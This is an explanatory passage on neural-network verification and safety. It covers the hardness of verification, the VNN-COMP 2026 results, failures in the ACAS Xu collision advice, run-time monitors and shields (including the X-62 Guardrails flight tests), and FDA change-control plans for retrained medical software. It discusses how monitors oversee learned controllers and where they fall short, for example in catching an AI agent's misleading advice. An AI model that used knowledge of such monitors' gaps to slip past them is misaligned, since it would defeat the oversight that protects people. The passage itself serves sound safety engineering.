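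Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for every network. Their proof, like Barceló and colleagues' proofs about explanations, turns a logic puzzle into a network, with inputs of 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Since a network accepts any number between 0 and 1, the proof needed a component to exclude the values in between. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that this component let some of these through, and repaired it. The problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. According to the journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), it is also hard for networks whose weights and biases take only three values.

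The repaired proof helps to explain why verification is hard. Once the on or off state of every ReLU neuron is fixed, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and computers solve those quickly. The difficulty comes from the number of neurons that could be either on or off within the region. A large network may therefore be easier to verify for tiny changes to one input than a small network is for a wide range of inputs.

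### The 2026 verification competition

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track cases (94 per cent). It proved the property in 1,982 cases, found a counterexample in 1,182, and gave one incorrect result. The program combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound, adjusts the slopes of the bounds to tighten them, and processes thousands of cases at once on graphics chips. It also won the previous competition, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

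The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 92 per cent. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so one AI system wrote much of the program that checks others. The organisers can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. They have no equally simple check for a claimed proof, and a bug in a verifier could produce a false one. They therefore compare the tools with each other, include some cases with known answers, and deduct 150 points for a wrong answer but award only 10 for a right one. In the longer term they want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

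The share of cases solved says little about the difficulty of verifying a typical network. The participants voted on which sets of problems to include in the main track, and nearly a third of its cases came from a single set with very small networks. Some sets had networks with only a few hundred parameters. Four others give an idea of the range:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
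| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten properties of the turning advice |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every pixel value by up to 1/255 of its range doesn't change the label |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and the whole picture don't change the label |

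The largest version of GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the largest network in the competition. The competition's vision transformers are a closer comparison because language models are also transformers, but GPT-3 is more than two million times their size. The vision transformers had only two or three layers each, and their designers had simplified them to make them easier to verify.

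For the sentence classifiers, the verifier checks only a small network, not the language model that supplies its input. One classifier detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer honestly. The language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which the small network then classifies. The researchers generated reworded versions of each sentence and drew a box around the resulting points. A proof covers everything in the box, but a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside it.

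Memory also limits what can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe a network with one layer of 262,144 neurons whose weights take up about 4 gigabytes. Verifying it on a batch of 2,048 inputs took nearly 27 gigabytes. Dividing the work between two chips halved the memory needed on each. But in a deeper network, the same division forced the verifier to use interval bounds in places, and the output bounds were off by as much as 792. Another way of sharing the work left the output bounds unchanged but reduced peak memory by only 34 to 39 per cent.

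Developers can also train a network to be easy to verify, though it loses some accuracy. One classifier in the competition, trained this way on the CIFAR-10 photographs, labelled 83.5 per cent of the test photographs correctly. For 66 per cent, the verifier could prove that the label would stay correct under any change of up to 2/255 in the pixels. For changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures for a similar network were only 57 and 35 per cent. Ordinary networks label more than 95 per cent of these photographs correctly, but without such a guarantee.

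### What the proofs about aircraft left out

Each property in the ACAS Xu tests concerns one piece of advice in one situation. Preventing collisions, the system's purpose, depends on a long series of decisions and on how both aircraft move between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the whole sequence. They assumed favourable conditions, including perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and another aircraft that flies straight at a constant speed.

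They started from the outcomes to avoid, with the aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. Then they worked backwards one second at a time to see whether any of these outcomes could follow from a safe starting position. To make the calculation manageable, they rounded the positions, speeds and directions before feeding them to the networks, and replayed any failure on the original system without the rounding. It usually took less than a minute to find a near collision that also happened in the original system. In one case, an aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the networks turned it back into that path.

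Ordinary testing would have missed many of these failures. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters. When both aircraft started at the same height, each batch contained about 17 near collisions on average. When they started at different heights and were converging, only about one batch in 14 would contain any. Random tests never found a failure when the controlled aircraft was flying faster than 452 feet per second, although the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

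The researchers proved safety for speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but the system is meant to work from 100 feet per second upwards, and the proof applies to the version that rounds its inputs. These failures show that 42 networks can pass a sensible test of their advice and still steer an aircraft into danger. They don't show that aircraft would be safer without the system, which could prevent many more collisions than it causes.

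Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, had more success with similar networks, proving that they kept aircraft apart as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within assumed limits. With looser limits, some encounters might be unsafe, though changing the controllers could restore the guarantee. Either way, the proof depends on assumptions about what pilots and aircraft might do, and it can't show that those assumptions are correct.

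In mathematics, people can check a proof without understanding how an algorithm found it. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that it came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Mathematicians had stated the conjecture exactly years before, so people only needed to confirm that the statement in Lean matched it.

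People want a car's vision system to have a property such as "always detects a pedestrian". No one can define a pedestrian exactly in terms of pixels, so verifiers prove that small changes to particular photographs don't alter the label. Such a proof is useful, but it covers only those photographs and small changes to them. It wouldn't have helped Pomerleau's steering network at the bridge, because a bridge differs too much from a grassy roadside to count as a small change.

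### A trusted backup

A lender may be unable to prove that its neural network refuses every applicant with no income, but it can add a line of code that refuses them whatever the network outputs. This is the idea behind a run-time monitor, a simpler component that checks a learned system's actions during use and can override them. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes such monitors as the most likely way to certify advanced aircraft controllers in the near term, until engineers can prove more about neural networks.

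A refusal is always available to the lender, but a moving vehicle can't escape danger in an instant, so its monitor has to act early. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the standard solution, the Simplex design, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has three parts:

- A high-performance controller, which may be too complex to verify, is normally in charge.
- A simple backup controller, which engineers understand well, can keep the system safe from a known set of starting conditions.
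- A monitor switches to the backup before the system leaves that set.

Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main flight controller has a backup based on the older Boeing 747.

A self-driving car might have a learned controller and a backup that only brakes. From speed *v*, with the brakes slowing it at a rate *a*, the car stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a dry road, where *a* might be 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres. A monitor can leave the learned controller in charge until an obstacle is almost that close, with an allowance for reaction time, and then trigger the backup, regardless of why the controller failed to brake.

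On a wet road, *a* might be only 4, and the car would need 50 metres to stop. If the monitor were still set for a dry road, it would brake 25 metres from the obstacle and the car would hit it at about 51 km/h. The engineers could set the monitor for a wet road at all times, but then the car would brake unnecessarily on dry ones, and other drivers might cut into the longer gap. The monitor also needs the obstacle's position. If this comes from a learned vision system, the monitor's guarantee fails whenever that system misses an obstacle.

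Fighter jets already use this approach to avoid hitting the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which contains no neural network, compares the aircraft's path with the terrain and, if it predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It waits until after a human pilot would have acted, to interfere as little as possible with the mission.

### Shielding a system that learns by trial and error

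A system that learns from rewards has to try actions to find out what they do, so it can cause harm before it has learned anything. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) proposes calculating in advance which actions could lead to a forbidden outcome. The resulting monitor, called a shield, either gives the system a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. It can operate during training and afterwards.

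For example, a warehouse robot learns to collect parcels on a grid of nine squares. On each turn it can stay where it is or move one square up, down, left or right. There is an open stairwell at C3, and a conveyor belt at B3 carries anything on it into the stairwell:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | floor | floor | floor |
| B | floor | floor | belt |
| C | floor | floor | stairwell |

The designers can build the shield as follows:

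1. They mark the stairwell, C3, as unsafe.
2. They mark every square from which no action is sure to avoid an unsafe square. This adds B3, because the belt moves the robot whatever it does.
3. They repeat the second step until it adds nothing. Here it stops at once, since a robot on any other square can stay put.
4. They forbid every move from a safe square to an unsafe one, which rules out moving down from A3 and right from B2 or C2.

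The robot can now try any of its other moves. A rule that checked only whether the next move led into the stairwell would have let the robot step onto the belt.

The shield's protection depends on the map. Suppose staff sometimes put a second belt at A3, running down to the first. If the designers know about this but the robot can't tell when the belt is there, they must mark A3 as unsafe. The robot can then never collect a parcel from that square, even if the belt is there only one day a year. If the designers don't know, the shield will allow the robot onto A3, and one day it will end up in the stairwell. Real surroundings also have far more than nine squares, and each moving object multiplies the number of possible situations, so designers usually have to simplify the model before they can calculate a shield.

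### Fourteen tests on a fighter jet

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to try out new control software. Guardrails blends in a backup manoeuvre gradually instead of switching to it abruptly. The manoeuvre is a level U-turn, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary on the map and keeps it from climbing or descending further.

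Many times a second, a monitor like this has to answer a hypothetical question: if the backup took over now, how close would the aircraft come to breaking a limit? Call that smallest margin *h*. The command that goes to the aircraft is then

(1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command, where *λ* = *e*^(−*βh*)

The designers choose *β*, which sets how early the backup starts to affect the command. If *β* were 0.01 per foot, the backup would contribute less than 1 per cent of the command at a margin of 500 feet, 37 per cent at 100 feet, and all of it at zero. If the pilot pulled up at 4 g with a margin of 100 feet and the backup's command was 1 g, the aircraft would receive a command of about 2.9 g. Singletary and colleagues proved that this blending keeps the aircraft within the limits whatever the pilot does, provided their model of the aircraft is right.

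In September 2024, the researchers carried out fourteen tests over five flights. In one, the pilot tried to fly below a floor of 18,700 feet and above a ceiling of 22,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. Other tests involved boundaries on the map and limits on the forces the pilot would feel. The researchers count all fourteen tests as successes.

The tests also revealed a small error in the model. In the test of forces, Guardrails limited the commands to between 0.2 and 4 g. Under the model, this guaranteed that the aircraft would stay within the same range, but in flight the measured force went outside it by a fraction of a g. The breach was harmless. The model also represents the aircraft as a single point and leaves out wind.

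A person flew the aircraft in every test, although AI can also fly the VISTA. The proof assumes almost nothing about the pilot, which is a good reason to expect that Guardrails would restrain a learned controller too. The flights alone are weak evidence of this because, even if they were independent trials, fourteen successes could only support a failure rate below about 19 per cent. Most of the confidence therefore has to come from the proof and the model.

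Engineers testing a learned controller would probably add further protection. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the risks of a hypothetical flight in which a neural network steers one aircraft into formation with another. A monitor would keep the network's aircraft inside a set area and away from the other aircraft, and a safety pilot would be ready to take over. The team would rehearse every flight in simulation, fly only in daylight, and test the monitor separately with a scripted controller before relying on it to restrain the network.

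Monitors work best when a computer can measure the danger and a safe alternative is always available. Altitude is easy to measure, and an aircraft can usually turn away. A monitor could similarly stop an AI agent from spending more than £100. It would be much harder to build one that stopped the agent from giving misleading advice, because no simple component can recognise every misleading sentence.

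### Agreeing on changes in advance

A monitor of this kind still works after developers retrain the network it supervises, because it doesn't depend on the network's weights. Proofs about the original network no longer apply, and neither does much of the evidence from testing. This is a particular problem for medical software, because doctors want it to improve as hospitals collect more data, but there may be no trusted backup that could correct a wrong diagnosis.

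In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future changes that the manufacturer can then make without applying again. The FDA had already authorised Caption Guidance with such a plan in February 2020. This software helps medical staff who aren't ultrasound specialists take images of the heart.

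The FDA's guidance of December 2024 on AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan have three parts:

- **A description of the changes.** They should be specific enough for the manufacturer to test, and they must keep the device within its intended use.
- **A protocol for making them.** This covers the collection of data, the retraining, the tests that a new version must pass, and the way it reaches users.
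- **An assessment of their impact.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes might affect one another.

Suppose a company sells software that detects an irregular heartbeat. Its plan lets it retrain the network on recordings from new hospitals and release the new version if it detects at least 92 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags at most 10 per cent of healthy people. Under the plan, the company couldn't release a version that detects 95 per cent of real cases but wrongly flags 12 per cent of healthy people. It also couldn't use the plan to start detecting a different disease.

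This limits how much worse the software can get on average, at least for patients like those in the test. It does much less to limit what happens to any one patient. Even if the old and new versions are equally accurate, they may make different mistakes, so the new one may misdiagnose some patients whom the old one diagnosed correctly. The company could reduce this risk by also limiting how many diagnoses may change, but that would prevent some improvements.

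Repeated attempts are another weakness. If a retrained version that is slightly too inaccurate has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the company tries 20 such versions, each on a fresh sample of patients, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Reusing the same patients would gradually fit the software to them. A careful plan would therefore limit the number of attempts, or require the winning version to pass again on patients who were not used to choose it.
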